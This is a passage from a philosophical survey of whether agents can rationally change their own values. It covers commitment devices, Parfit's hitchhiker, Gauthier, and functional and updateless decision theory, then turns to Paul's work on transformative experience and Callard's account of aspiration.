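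MacIntosh doubts that the strictest version is coherent. He describes someone who wants harm minimized, never to prefer an act that conflicts with this, always to act as a person who hates harm would, and never to become less like such a person. In the deterrence case, the first preference favours the change and the last forbids it, so he calls the set ill-ordered and its owner irrational. But many rational people have conflicting preferences, such as for a large house and a short commute, and they need only be able to rank the available combinations. A leader can do that if she puts her refusal to corrupt herself first. MacIntosh also suggests that a plausible morality would rank preventing harm higher. Kavka has some sympathy with this. He says that when a person lets the disaster happen rather than corrupt himself, we suspect him of caring too much about his own purity. But this is a moral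 judgment about what to value most, and it does not follow from the rule that one should maximize on one's preferences.

People may also want to keep a desire for reasons unrelated to virtue. In what MacIntosh calls the Gift Dilemma, someone will give you a thing you badly want only if you come to want badly not to have it. Changing your desire gets you what you want if you only want to own the thing, though you will be unhappy to have it. If you also want to enjoy it, changing defeats the purpose. MacIntosh argues that rational people need not always want to enjoy what they get. Nobody calls a parent irrational for making a will so that her children will be secure after her death, when she will no longer want anything. On his account, rational agents try to bring about what they now prefer, whether or not they will still prefer it when it happens.

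The example of the will is persuasive, but unlike the dead parent, who does not dislike her children's security, the person with the gift will wish they did not have it. MacIntosh takes up this objection in a second version of the marbles story, in which the neighbour will force five marbles on the man if he comes to hate marbles. Either his present wish for marbles or his later wish to have none will go unsatisfied, so he may seem to have no reason to change. MacIntosh replies that the man has to choose by the values he holds when he makes the choice, and by those values five marbles are better than none, however much he will dislike them later. This reply follows from the argument's first premise, and someone who thinks that foreseen wishes should already count will reject both the premise and the reply.

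A last worry is that the agent might not survive the change. If people just are their present preferences, nobody can get what they want by changing, because a different person will exist afterwards. MacIntosh imagines Christ acquiring the values of Dr Strangelove to protect his people from an evil empire. MacIntosh replies that if Christ changes because his own values recommend it, he survives, as people do when they change a belief in response to evidence. He might not survive if somebody wiped and reconditioned his brain. This reply is weaker when the rational way to change is to arrange such a procedure for oneself. But many aims don't require the agent to survive. MacIntosh mentions a person with a contagious disease who can save others only by burning his own body, and who may rationally do so if he most wants them to be safe.

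Lewis's title comes from a case that raises all these issues. The Devil offers to save seven souls that would otherwise have had little chance, in return for yours. He insists on a genuine damned soul, so you would become a hater of God rather than suffer in hell with a pure heart. Lewis thinks a Christian should dismiss the story as bogus, since the Devil has no power to buy or sell salvation. But if the offer were real, MacIntosh's argument would imply that someone who most wanted the seven to be saved should accept it. This would not follow for someone who most wanted to go on loving God.

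## Getting the benefit through commitments instead of new values

The rival in Kavka's deterrence puzzle cared only about whether the leader would retaliate, not why, so a machine that retaliated automatically would have deterred it as well as new values did. In cases like this, an agent may not need new values, because it can commit now to what it will do later and still want the same things.

If making a commitment and adopting new values would lead to the same conduct, they are equally good by the agent's present values, but their risks differ. New values can affect conduct that nobody meant to change. A commitment is more likely to be broken, because an agent that still has its old values has a reason to escape the commitment once keeping it works against those values.

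### Binding from outside

Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens' song and survive, so he ordered his crew to tie him to the mast and to ignore him if he later asked to go free. A modern "Ulysses contract" is a similar arrangement, such as a psychiatric patient's request that doctors treat him in a future episode of illness even if he refuses at the time. These arrangements don't need the person's later cooperation, so they can work even if his values have changed completely.

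Spohn's *Strategic Rationality* treats the mast as an example of planning for one's future desires. Another is a former smoker who turns down a cigarette because he might enjoy it and become addicted again. In standard decision theory, a plan can depend on what the agent will learn. Spohn lets it depend on any future state of the agent, including new desires, and asks the agent to judge whether each possible future self has a superior, inferior or incomparable point of view. Roughly, the agent should seek out the superior selves, guard against the inferior ones and not worry about the rest. Ulysses needs the rope because he regards his enchanted self as inferior. Spohn accepts that the theory remains formal until someone says which selves are superior, so Anna would have to decide whether a year at the sanctuary would improve her point of view or only change it.

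An agent can also use commitments to influence other people. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) models a robot's commitment as removing some of its own later options. A person wants the robot to do either task A or task B. The robot can pick a task at once, or it can commit to doing A if she presses one button and B if she presses the other. Once she presses a button, the committed robot can only do the matching task. Without the commitment, it could still do either task, so she could not rely on the buttons. The robot's aims are the same with or without the commitment.

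Delegating a decision to a program works in a similar way. *Conditional Recall* (2025) describes "program equilibrium", which the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced in 2004. Each player commits to a piece of source code and inspects the other's code before they interact. The method can fail if a player can't inspect all of the code, or if its owner can alter it afterwards. Legal contracts never cover every case and cost money to enforce. In all these arrangements, the commitment is useful only if the other side believes it.

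### Parfit's hitchhiker

Derek Parfit imagined a driver who finds a traveller dying in the desert and will take her to the city only if she agrees to pay when they arrive. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) sets the fare at $1,000 and assumes that dying would be as bad for the traveller as losing $1,000,000. Nothing can force the traveller to pay once they arrive, but the driver can tell a lie from an honest promise 99% of the time. Suppose the traveller cares only about her money and her life.

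If the traveller is a causal decision theorist, she will not pay. Once she is in the city, paying would cost her $1,000 and bring her nothing, since it can't affect a ride she has already had. She can work this out in the desert, so any promise she makes is a lie, and she gets the ride only if the driver fails to notice. Her expected loss is

0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

Someone who really will pay loses $1,000 if the driver believes her and her life if the driver doesn't. Her expected loss is

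0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990

Before she meets the driver, the causal decision theorist should therefore be willing to spend up to $979,010 on anything that would make her pay the fare. In general, let p be the chance that the driver judges correctly, F the fare and L the loss from dying. Being a payer is better when

p > L / (2L − F)

With these numbers, the driver needs to be right only slightly more than half the time. If the fare were $500,000, she would have to be right more than two-thirds of the time.

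The traveller could make herself pay by changing her values, as MacIntosh recommends. If she came to value keeping her word at $1,500, paying in the city would be worth a net $500 to her. She could also keep her values and change her rule for making decisions. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a causal decision theorist, given the chance, would stop using causal decision theory for future problems of this kind. She would go on using it for problems already under way, because altering herself cannot affect a prediction someone has already made. They think the correct theory of rational choice would not advise people to abandon it. Some causal decision theorists, including Simon Burgess and James Joyce, reply that such inconsistency over time is rational.

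### Gauthier's constrained maximization

Gauthier thought that people could do better by becoming trustworthy, without caring any more about others than they do now. A trustworthy person, whom he called a constrained maximizer, keeps agreements with people who are similarly disposed, even when breaking them would be better for her. Suppose that two people can each give the other a benefit worth 10, and that giving it means losing 4. If both do so, each gains 6, but someone who takes the benefit and gives nothing back gains 10. If others recognize a trustworthy person nine times out of ten and make agreements only with people they trust, she can expect 0.9 × 6 = 5.4. A schemer who fools them three times out of ten can expect 0.3 × 10 = 3. To do better than the trustworthy person, the schemer would have to fool them more than 54% of the time.

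This explains why Gauthier needed people to be "translucent", meaning that others can often see their real intentions. Parfit says in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* that Gauthier later gave up the claim that people cannot deceive one another. Parfit thinks the argument fails without that claim, because people would then do even better by appearing trustworthy while remaining self-interested.

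Gauthier also argued that if it is rational to have a disposition, it is rational to act on it, even when the particular act is bad for the agent. On this view, the traveller acts rationally when she hands over the $1,000.

### Parfit's objection

Parfit argues that it can be rational to acquire a disposition and irrational to act on it. He imagines two people on a desert island who can read each other's intentions. One has a bomb and hopes to enslave the other by threatening to set it off. The other man's only defence is to become a threat-ignorer, someone who never gives in, because threatening him will then be pointless. He does this, but in a momentary lapse the man with the bomb threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut, and the threat-ignorer knows that refusing will kill him.

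Gauthier at first accepted that the threat-ignorer should refuse, because he had good reason to expect the disposition to make his life go better. Gauthier later added that the threat-ignorer must still have reason to think that acquiring the disposition made his life go better. Parfit responds by changing the story so that the man would have died some time ago without his disposition, and a rescue party has just landed on the beach. The disposition has been good for him on the whole, so on Gauthier's revised view he should still keep the coconut and die minutes before he would have been free.

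Gauthier could weaken his claim further and say that it is rational to act on a disposition only while having it makes one's life go better. The threat-ignorer could then rationally hand over the coconut. But trustworthiness mostly benefits people while they negotiate an agreement. When someone could break a promise quickly and in secret, she would be better off losing her trustworthiness for just long enough to break it. The traveller is in this position once she reaches the city, so this version would not make it rational for her to pay.

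Parfit considers several other replies. Gauthier might say that a person who cannot overcome his disposition cannot be irrational for acting on it. But if the threat-ignorer cannot hand over the coconut, this may excuse him without making his refusal rational. Gauthier might also say that anyone who accepts a policy must accept the acts it requires. Parfit answers that the policy requires only the disposition, and that the acts are unwelcome side effects. Lastly, people might do better if they believed Gauthier's view. That would make the belief useful, but it could still be false. For example, a demon might reward people for the false belief that rational agents must be called Bertie and wear a pink bow tie.

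Parfit's other main example, which he calls Schelling's Case, makes Gauthier's claim about acts even harder to accept. A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so threats no longer work on him. While the drug lasts, he beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Gauthier replied that these acts are useful because they convince the robber that the man is insane. Parfit then supposes that the robber saw him take the drug and is already convinced. The acts now do only harm. Gauthier still has to call them rational, because they come from an advantageous disposition.

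Parfit's argument about the acts is convincing, but it doesn't make the dispositions less useful. He says that the ordinary theory of self-interest also advises people to acquire them if they can. But someone who thinks it would be irrational to pay may find it hard to become a person who pays. Gauthier thought that nobody could form an intention to retaliate while believing that retaliation would be irrational. Parfit thinks people can sometimes acquire such dispositions through drugs or hypnosis, though these methods have drawbacks.

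### Resolute choice

In the philosopher Edward McClennen's theory of resolute choice, the traveller pays because paying was part of her plan. McClennen contrasts resolute choosers with "sophisticated" ones, who predict what they will want at each later stage and reject any plan they would then abandon. A sophisticated traveller knows she would not pay in the city, so she rejects the plan of taking the ride and paying. A resolute traveller chooses the plan that looks best at the outset and carries it out unless something happens that she had not allowed for. She would still like to keep the $1,000, but she doesn't reconsider whether to pay.

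It is easier to see why someone would stick to a plan that has worked than one that has failed. The traveller is alive because she was willing to pay, whereas a leader who planned to deter an attack by threatening retaliation knows, once attacked, that her plan has failed. Parfit grants that the prospects of someone in the leader's position once depended on her willingness to carry out the threat, but asks why she should stick to it now.

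Justifying an act by the plan it belongs to also raises a more general problem. Schwarz's *A plan you shouldn't follow (even if you think you will)* describes a choice between two doors. One leads to a transparent box containing $7. The other leads to two opaque boxes, in which a psychologist has placed money after working out which box you would take. In this case, a plan can have the highest expected utility and still require acts that do not maximize expected utility, even if you are certain to follow it. A resolute chooser therefore needs some further reason to carry out each step.

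### Functional and updateless decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares offer such a reason, and it does not depend on having made a plan. In their functional decision theory, the agent considers what would happen if her decision procedure gave each possible answer. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) also defends the theory.

The driver makes her judgment by modelling how the traveller decides. The traveller's decision procedure therefore affects both what she does in the city and what the driver expected her to do. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to two calculators on opposite sides of the world working out the same sum. Neither affects the other, but it would be odd to imagine one giving a different answer while the other's answer stayed the same. They call this relation "subjunctive dependence".

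Let u₀ be the traveller's utility function, x what she has observed, and F(x) the output of her decision procedure when she has observed x. The expression "do" means setting a variable to some value and recalculating only what depends on it. Slightly simplified, the two theories choose the act a that maximizes

Causal: E[u₀ | do(act = a), x]

Functional: E[u₀ | do(F(x) = a)]

A causal decision theorist in the city treats the driver's judgment as fixed, so she compares losing $1,000 with losing nothing. A functional decision theorist considers what would follow if her decision procedure recommended refusing to pay in the city. The driver would probably have expected this and left her in the desert, so refusing has an expected loss of $990,000. Paying has an expected loss of only $10,990, so she pays. Both formulas contain the same u₀ because the two theorists care about exactly the same things.

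| Traveller | What she does in the city | Expected loss by u₀ |
|---|---|---|
| Causal decision theorist | Keeps the money | $990,000 |
| Causal decision theorist with a binding contract that the driver trusts | Pays | $10,990 |
| Causal decision theorist who has come to value keeping her word at $1,500 | Pays | $10,990 |
| Functional decision theorist | Pays | $10,990 |

Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, gets the same result by choosing a policy, a rule that assigns an act to every possible observation. The agent chooses the policy with the highest expected utility, using the probabilities it had before it observed anything. By those probabilities, "pay on reaching the city" does better than "keep the money", even after the agent has arrived safely. Yudkowsky and Soares also prefer a version of functional decision theory that chooses policies, though they think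 the difference matters only in some problems with several agents.

The same reasoning makes functional decision theorists ignore many threats. In one of Yudkowsky and Soares's examples, a blackmailer demands $1,000 and will otherwise release information that would do $1,000,000 of damage to the victim. She makes the threat only if she predicts that the victim will pay. Suppose she wrongly makes this prediction about 0.09% of the people who would refuse. A policy of refusing then costs $900 on average, while a policy of paying always costs $1,000. The functional decision theorist refuses, even if she has already received the threat and knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake. If the error rate were above 0.1%, she would pay. (Yudkowsky and Soares give 0.011% as a rate at which she should pay, which seems to be a slip for 0.11%.)

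Functional decision theory therefore doesn't avoid Parfit's objection. If the man with the bomb very rarely makes threats that won't work, a threat-ignorer who follows the theory should still refuse to hand over the coconut. Gauthier tried to revise his view to avoid this result, but Yudkowsky and Soares accept similar results in their own cases.

### Objections and replies

MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, gives a starker example. You have to take one of two open boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will burn you to death. The right one is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor who died long ago put the bomb in the left box because she expected you to take the right one. If she had expected you to take the left one, she would have put no bomb in it. Her error rate was one in a trillion trillion. You can see the bomb, and nobody will ever predict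 your behaviour again.

Under functional decision theory, you should take the left box. Someone with a policy of taking it almost always finds it empty and saves $100. By this calculation, the policy is worthwhile unless burning to death is worse than losing about $10²⁶. MacAskill objects that you know exactly what each box contains, so you should choose the better outcome. He calls this principle Guaranteed Payoffs and thinks any plausible theory must satisfy it.

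Abram Demski, who defends updateless decision theory, replies that the story itself includes the chance of other outcomes, so the agent should judge policies by the probabilities that held before it saw the bomb. MacAskill objects that earlier probabilities are often out of date. For example, someone may have expected to prefer avocado sandwiches and then found she likes hummus better. Demski answers that the policy of choosing whichever sandwich she turns out to like scores best even by her earlier probabilities. This resolves the sandwich case but not the disagreement about the bomb. Demski's standard is sensible for somebody designing an agent before the predictor examines it, but it's much harder to see why someone already looking at the bomb should adopt it.

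MacAskill suggests judging acts and agents separately by causal decision theory. On this view, the right act for the traveller in the city is to keep the money, even though the right kind of person to be is one who pays. This is close to Parfit's view and gives a causal decision theorist the same reason to change in advance.

A commenter on MacAskill's essay raised a problem that bears on whether the theory leaves an agent's values unchanged. If the predictor works by running a simulation that also sees a bomb, you can't tell whether you are the simulation or the real person. Someone who cares only about himself would take the right box, because the choice matters to him only if he is real. Updateless decision theory cannot represent this kind of selfishness, since its utility function ranks whole histories of the world without marking anyone in them as "me", so an agent that follows it has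 to care about its copies. Another commenter replied that even a selfish person would want to commit himself to the left box before opening his eyes. But if he hadn't made that commitment, adopting the theory in its usual form would require him to change his values.

Another group of objections concerns subjunctive dependence. If a decision procedure is a mathematical function, it could not have given a different answer, so an agent who considers what would happen if it had is reasoning about something mathematically impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no satisfactory account of how to do this. Kocurek's *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* is about this gap. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz points out that in ordinary mathematical reasoning anything follows from a falsehood, so supposing a different answer would support every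 conclusion. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that mathematicians reason sensibly about conjectures that may be false, and that an agent needs to know only how predictions would change. Schwarz suggests that the agent could instead suppose that she is the kind of person who pays, which involves no impossibility.

It may also be unclear whether two people or machines are using the same procedure. MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours does not. It may be computing something different, or people there may use the minus sign for positive numbers. He thinks there is no fact about which it is doing until someone interprets the symbols. He adds that a predictor could do better than chance without modelling anyone's reasoning, for example by knowing that Scots tend to take one box in Newcomb's problem and English people tend to take two. Functional decision theory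 would then recommend taking both boxes, although the case for taking one was supposed to be a main motivation for the theory. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) compares modelling another agent's decisions to judging it by its reputation, which makes the idea more familiar but leaves it unclear what counts as modelling. The theory's result about such predictors seems correct in the traveller's case, because a driver who went only by accents would not be responding to what she will do, so no commitment would help her.

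*When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) examines where the boundary lies. It begins with the smoking lesion problem, in which a lesion causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, but smoking itself is harmless. Nearly everyone agrees with causal decision theory that a person who wants to smoke should do so. In the second version, the lesion affects the rule people use to make decisions, and further changes lead to Newcomb's problem. Anyone who accepts the causal answer at the start and rejects it at the end has to say where it stops being right. The paper argues that functional decision theory should also recommend smoking in the second version, since other people's decisions make no difference to the smoker.

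Schwarz doubts that functional decision theorists do better. Someone already being blackmailed is better off paying a small sum than being ruined, though a reputation for refusing might have protected her from the threat. He also imagines a man who is sure that having children would make him miserable, but who values being alive and thinks his father followed functional decision theory in the same situation. The theory implies that he should have children, because if it implied the opposite, he would probably never have been born.

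Schwarz recommends that someone who wants to build a successful agent give it causal decision theory and a different utility function. A very proud person will refuse to pay a blackmailer because she would rather see them both suffer, and prisoners who care about each other will not betray each other. This is MacIntosh's method applied in advance, and it is often the more practical method for human beings. People know how to raise a child to be proud or loyal, but it's far from clear that they could teach her to burn to death for the sake of a policy.

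### When conduct is not enough

A brief remark by Bostrom applies to all these methods. He describes an agent that believes similar agents exist elsewhere in the universe and treats its own choices as evidence about theirs. The agent might adopt an altruistic final goal towards them, because this would be evidence that they had done the same. Bostrom observes that it could get an equivalent outcome by choosing at each moment to act as if it had that goal.

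Whether commitments can replace new values depends on what others respond to. If the resulting world depends only on what an agent would do in every possible circumstance, and not on its values, then an agent that can commit itself to any conduct never needs new values. One can test a particular case by asking whether any outcome the agent cares about would change if its motives were different but its conduct stayed the same. In the hitchhiker case none would, because the driver wants her $1,000 and will accept it equally from someone who loves honesty and from someone who follows functional decision theory.

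Yudkowsky and Soares restrict their claims in a similar way. They call a problem fair if the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in it, and they argue that functional decision theory does at least as well as its rivals in fair problems. In MacIntosh's example, a neighbour gives a man five marbles only if he comes to want exactly five. This problem is unfair because she rewards the man's desire, and he cannot earn the marbles by acting as if he had it.

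Some people also care only about conduct but have to judge it from motives. If the driver could recognize a love of honesty but not a functional decision theorist, she might leave him in the desert even though he would have paid. A visible contract would solve this problem. Friendship is harder, because a friend may want something that no contract can provide.

Suppose Martin cares only about his own comfort, but has noticed that people with close friends have better lives. He decides to treat his neighbour Joan exactly as a devoted friend would. He drives her to hospital at night and turns down a better job abroad because she is ill. In return he gets company and help when he needs it. As long as Joan doesn't discover his reasons, she responds to him as she would to a real friend.

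But Joan wants a friend who is fond of her. If she learns that Martin has been following a policy, she will probably feel deceived, and proving that he would never let her down won't help, because she never doubted what he would do. Even if she never finds out, Martin may not have what he wanted. If he wanted company, he has it, but if his target worlds, the futures he wants to bring about, are those in which he and Joan are friends, he has only made her believe that they are in one.

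If Martin also committed himself to feeling what a friend feels, he would acquire a new final value, assuming this means being glad when Joan is well, apart from any benefit to himself. He may acquire that value even if he commits only to looking after her, since people often grow fond of those they look after. His commitment would then have been a way of replacing his values.

Parenthood is different because much of what a child needs depends on how the parent acts. In Bostrom's example, someone decides to have a child without particularly liking children. Suppose she keeps her present values and commits to doing whatever a loving parent would do. The child will have meals, a safe home and help with homework. But the parent will also face thousands of small situations that no plan covers, often when she is tired, and will have to work out each time what a loving parent would do. Children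 also respond to warmth and attention, which many people find hard to produce on purpose. An agent with perfect control over its behaviour might manage all this, so this part of the problem is practical.

The rest depends on why she wants a child. If she wants somebody to inherit the farm, good conduct may be enough. Bostrom suggests that a person in her position may instead have a final value of becoming someone who cares about another individual for their own sake. Or she may want the experiences and social role of a parent, which necessarily include a change in her goals. In either case, she can't get what she wants by acting as if she loved the child, because it requires that she actually does.

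## Futures that cannot be judged until the agent has changed

Kavka's leader and Anna could predict how they would change and compare the results. But someone who wants to love a child for its own sake may have no idea what loving one is like, and may be unable to predict how life with a child would feel or which of her present concerns she would keep. She then can't say whether her target worlds are as good as she hopes.

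### Learning something new and becoming someone new

The philosopher L. A. Paul made this problem prominent with her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*, which distinguishes two ways an experience can transform someone. An epistemically transformative experience teaches people what that experience is like, which they could not have learned any other way. Paul illustrates this with Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room and knows every scientific fact about colour. When Mary leaves the room and sees something red, she learns what seeing red is like. A personally transformative experience changes what people care about most.

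Either can happen without the other. Tasting durian, a pungent fruit, teaches people something new without changing their values. Anna's year at the sanctuary might change her values even if she had worked with animals before and found nothing unfamiliar. Paul thinks a first child transforms most parents in both ways.

### Paul's argument

Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, considers a couple who decide whether to have a first child by imagining what it would be like. The argument has five steps:

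1. To choose rationally, people must be able to assign at least approximate values to the relevant outcomes.
2. For a couple who decide in the usual way, the relevant outcomes are mainly what it would be like for them to have a child and what it would be like to remain childless.
3. Nobody can know the value of a radically new kind of experience before having it.
4. Having a first child is a radically new kind of experience.
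5. The couple therefore have no rational basis for valuing it, and if they choose by what they imagine, they do not choose rationally.

The conclusion applies equally to people who decide against a child because they imagine they would hate being parents. If they turn out to be right, they were lucky. The usual rules for choosing under ignorance don't help, because they work without probabilities but still need values for the outcomes, which a couple deciding whether to have a child can't supply. The maximin rule, for example, favours the option whose worst outcome is least bad, but the couple don't know how bad the worst outcome would be. Listing the possible outcomes as "it tastes delicious" and "it tastes disgusting" doesn't solve the problem for someone who has never tried Vegemite either, because she still doesn't know how intense each experience would be.

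The second step limits the argument. A queen who needs an heir, for example, can rationally have a child for that reason. *Epistemic Transformation and Rational Choice* (Bykvist and Stefánsson 2017) therefore describes Paul's claim as conditional on what she sees as our culture's model of a rational decision. But Paul adds that the unknown experience might be so good or bad that it outweighs everything else, so an ordinary couple can't safely ignore it.

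None of the five steps mentions a change of values. If the experience also changes what people want, they have a second problem. Villiger (2024), in *Transformative Experience*, describes it as having to choose between present and transformed preferences while probably not knowing the transformed ones. Someone about to taste durian will judge it by the tastes she already has, but she doesn't know how much she will like it. Prospective parents don't know what parenthood will be like or what standard they will judge it by.

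### Asking people who have already changed

The obvious remedy is to ask parents, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* collects several arguments for doing so. Elizabeth Harman notes that someone who has raised a much younger sibling, or watched a close friend become a parent, has some evidence of what parenthood is like. Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa imagine a mystery box that gives everyone who looks inside a good experience they can't describe, and conclude that it is rational to look.

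Paul answers that parenthood is not transformative for someone whose earlier experience was similar enough to it. She adds that people who look inside the box are not choosing by what the experience will be like. Paul (2019) makes the same point about a woman who hears that motherhood will make her happier but still doesn't know what being a mother will be like. Paul also wants important choices to be authentic, meaning that the agent values the outcome from her own point of view rather than adopting someone else's valuation. She allows an exception when science can predict the value of an experience very accurately, as it can for long-term heroin use.

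The mystery box example seems to refute the third step as it stands, because people can know that an experience is good without knowing what it is like. Paul's claim about authenticity remains. Authenticity may be a reasonable ideal, but a person who falls short of it has not obviously chosen irrationally.

Statistics raise a similar issue. Paul cites surveys in which parents with children at home report lower life satisfaction on average than other people, though she calls the findings mixed. Suppose Sally has always thought that a child would make her happy, but stays childless because of the surveys. Paul finds this bizarre because Sally ignores her own feelings. Sarah Moss adds that an average helps only people who know they are not exceptional. Suppose half of all women found childbirth miraculous, but only a tenth of those who declined an epidural did. A woman who might decline one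 would not know that her chance was a half. But patients face the same difficulty whenever they consider an operation, and they reasonably use the best figures they have.

Testimony is less reliable when the experience has changed the witnesses' values. Paul (2019), in *Précis of "Transformative Experience"*, imagines that Dracula offers to make you a vampire and his followers all think you should accept. But they judge by vampires' values, so their enthusiasm shows only that you would probably approve afterwards. Asking people with similar tastes about durian avoids this problem, because eating it didn't change their tastes. Anna would learn little from former meat-eaters who are glad they stopped, since she already knows she would be glad too.

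### Probabilities for unknown utilities

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew argues that people don't need to know how good an outcome would be if they can assign probabilities to the possibilities. Suppose Nora values a childless life at 5. After talking to parents who once resembled her, she thinks that parenthood has a 60% chance of being worth 8 to her and a 40% chance of being worth 2. Its expected utility is then

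0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 2 = 5.6

so she should have a child. On this view, the utility of parenthood is one more uncertain fact. Yoaav Isaacs similarly concludes that transformative choices are simply choices with a great deal of uncertainty.

Paul replies that prospective parents can't reasonably narrow down the range of utilities or their probabilities. This seems too pessimistic, given how much is known about other parents' lives. But if the chance that parenthood is worth 8 were 50%, its expected utility would be exactly 5. Nora's decision therefore depends on a difference of ten percentage points, which a few conversations can hardly establish.

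Nora also has to ask whose utilities she has averaged. Suppose that half of the contented parents are contented partly because they stopped caring about painting, which Nora now lives for. They rate their lives at 8, but by her present values those lives are worth only 3. If the other ratings stay the same, the expected utility of parenthood by her present values is

0.3 × 8 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.4 × 2 = 4.1

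The same evidence now favours remaining childless. Pettigrew would give some weight to both sets of values, but probabilities alone don't determine how much.

### Choosing in order to find out

Paul's own solution is that people can choose a transformative experience to discover what it is like and who they will become, which she calls revelation. McQueen (2017), in *Choosing to be changed*, gives the example of Julia, a doctor in a small English town who is deciding whether to volunteer at a hospital in a war-torn part of Syria. Julia can't know what the work would be like or how it would change her, but she knows whether she values new experiences and wants to discover how they would change her. If she does, she can rationally go. As Krister Bykvist explains in a review for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, this gives her a way to compare the unknown outcome with the life she already has.

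Villiger summarizes several objections from critics. If an unknown experience can be bad enough to outweigh every known consideration, it can also outweigh the value of discovery. If discovery is valuable because of how it feels, Julia can't know its value in advance either. If it is valuable for some other reason, it belongs with the considerations that Paul thought insufficient. The value of discovery also wouldn't help Julia choose between Syria and having a child, because she would discover something either way.

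McQueen adds that curiosity is often a poor justification to give the people a decision affects, as when someone has a child to find out what it is like. McQueen recommends that people also consult their practical identity, meaning the roles, values and commitments they already endorse. Julia might go to Syria because she thinks doctors should work where people need them most. She has this reason now, whatever the work turns out to be like, but she can't be sure she will still accept it when she returns.

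Curiosity is one of an agent's present values, so a choice based on it can pass the current-values test. But curiosity gives her a reason to enter any unfamiliar future, including a terrible one. An agent who wants particular target worlds has to know whether they are worth having, which she can't learn from her curiosity about them.

### Big decisions

Edna Ullmann-Margalit's 2006 paper *Big Decisions: Opting, Converting, Drifting* influenced Paul but raises a different problem. She calls a decision big if it changes the core of a person's beliefs and desires and cannot be undone. She adds that people make such decisions knowingly and that the rejected option continues to matter to them. Emigrating or leaving a religious order could qualify.

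We normally call a choice rational if it makes sense given the agent's beliefs and desires. A big decision changes these. The old and new sets may each be consistent, yet the choice may look right by one and wrong by the other. Ullmann-Margalit therefore doubts that ordinary standards of rationality apply to such a choice. If a prospective emigrant could live through a perfect preview of her life abroad and remember all of it, she would have solved Paul's problem, but she would still have to decide which of her two sets of values to judge that life by.

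MacIntosh would answer that a rational choice serves the values the agent holds when she makes it. This settles which values count, but the emigrant may still know too little about her later life to judge it by those values.

According to Pereira, in *Transformative Experiences*, Ullmann-Margalit suggests making the change less abrupt. Someone thinking of becoming an astronaut can go to space camp and then try a simulator before committing to anything larger. Each stage gives her some idea of the next and a chance to turn back.

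### Aspiration

Many people try to acquire values they do not yet fully understand. For example, a student who finds most classical music dull might suspect she is missing something and enrol in a music appreciation class. In *The Problem of Self-Creation*, Callard (2018) calls this aspiration, and describes the student's reason for taking the class as "proleptic". She already understands part of this reason, such as wanting to share a friend's enthusiasm. The rest is the value of the music itself, which she will grasp only if she succeeds.

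Callard uses aspiration to answer a dilemma adapted from the philosopher Galen Strawson. If someone's new values follow from her old ones, she has only worked out what she was already committed to. For example, a person who joins a gym for her health may come to enjoy exercise, but she already saw the point of enjoying it. If the new values don't follow from the old ones, it is hard to see how the change could be her own doing. Approving of a value isn't enough to create it, because someone may conclude that she ought to care about politics and still not care.

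Callard's solution is to let the later self set the standard for the earlier one. The student tries to understand what a music lover hears, and counts her own boredom as a failure to hear it, rather than designing a future music lover to suit her present tastes. Her present desires and efforts still produce the later self, whose values only determine whether those efforts are going well, so the future does not have to cause the past.

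Suppose that, by the student's present values, the class would bring her 1 unit of enjoyment but take up evenings worth 3. On those values alone, she should stay at home. Callard accepts that aspirants pursue projects that are not the best way to satisfy their current preferences, so the student needs a reason to accept the net loss of 2 units. If she thinks the music is probably better than she can yet appreciate, she passes Skyrms's test for learning, because hearing that she will love Mahler in two years gives her a reason to think better of Mahler now. She is then uncertain about how good the music is, and her present and future values never conflicted as sharply as Anna's.

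If she has no reason to trust her later judgment, her later self's authority is much harder to defend. A recruit to a violent gang can also look up to the hardened member he is trying to become. Callard describes aspiration as a way of learning values, which assumes there is something to learn. The gang member's later approval doesn't settle whether he has learned something or lost something.

Callard might reply that this division is too neat for real aspirants, who on her account are torn between their old outlook and the one they are trying to acquire. That describes many people who take up a religion or an art, but those people have already begun to change. Aspiration explains how someone can rationally continue a change whose value she has started to see. It gives Anna no reason to begin, because she sees nothing wrong with her dinner. She might work at the sanctuary for the money and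 begin to aspire in her third month, but by then the animals would already have started to matter to her.

Callard's account weakens the third step of Paul's argument, that the agent remains ignorant until the experience is complete. A student who understands slightly more each week can judge whether to continue long before she becomes a music lover.

### Possibilities the agent cannot describe

The couple in Paul's example can name the outcome they are unable to value, but sometimes people can't even do that. A woman deciding in 1950 whether to study electronics could have listed a good salary or a dull job among the possible results, but not a passion for writing free software with strangers around the world.

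Decision theorists use the term "awareness growth" when an agent comes to consider a larger set of possible outcomes. According to Villiger, Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson (2022) argue that Paul's problem with new experiences is an instance of the general problem of how to act when one's awareness may grow.

In the ordinary theory of probability, the agent starts with a complete list of possibilities whose probabilities add up to 1. When she learns E, she rules out everything incompatible with it and rescales the rest:

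P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E)

This rule can remove possibilities from the list but cannot add any. The agent assigns no probability, not even zero, to a possibility it has not thought of. London and Mohseni's theorem about refining values applies only to options the agent already values, so it doesn't cover such a possibility either.

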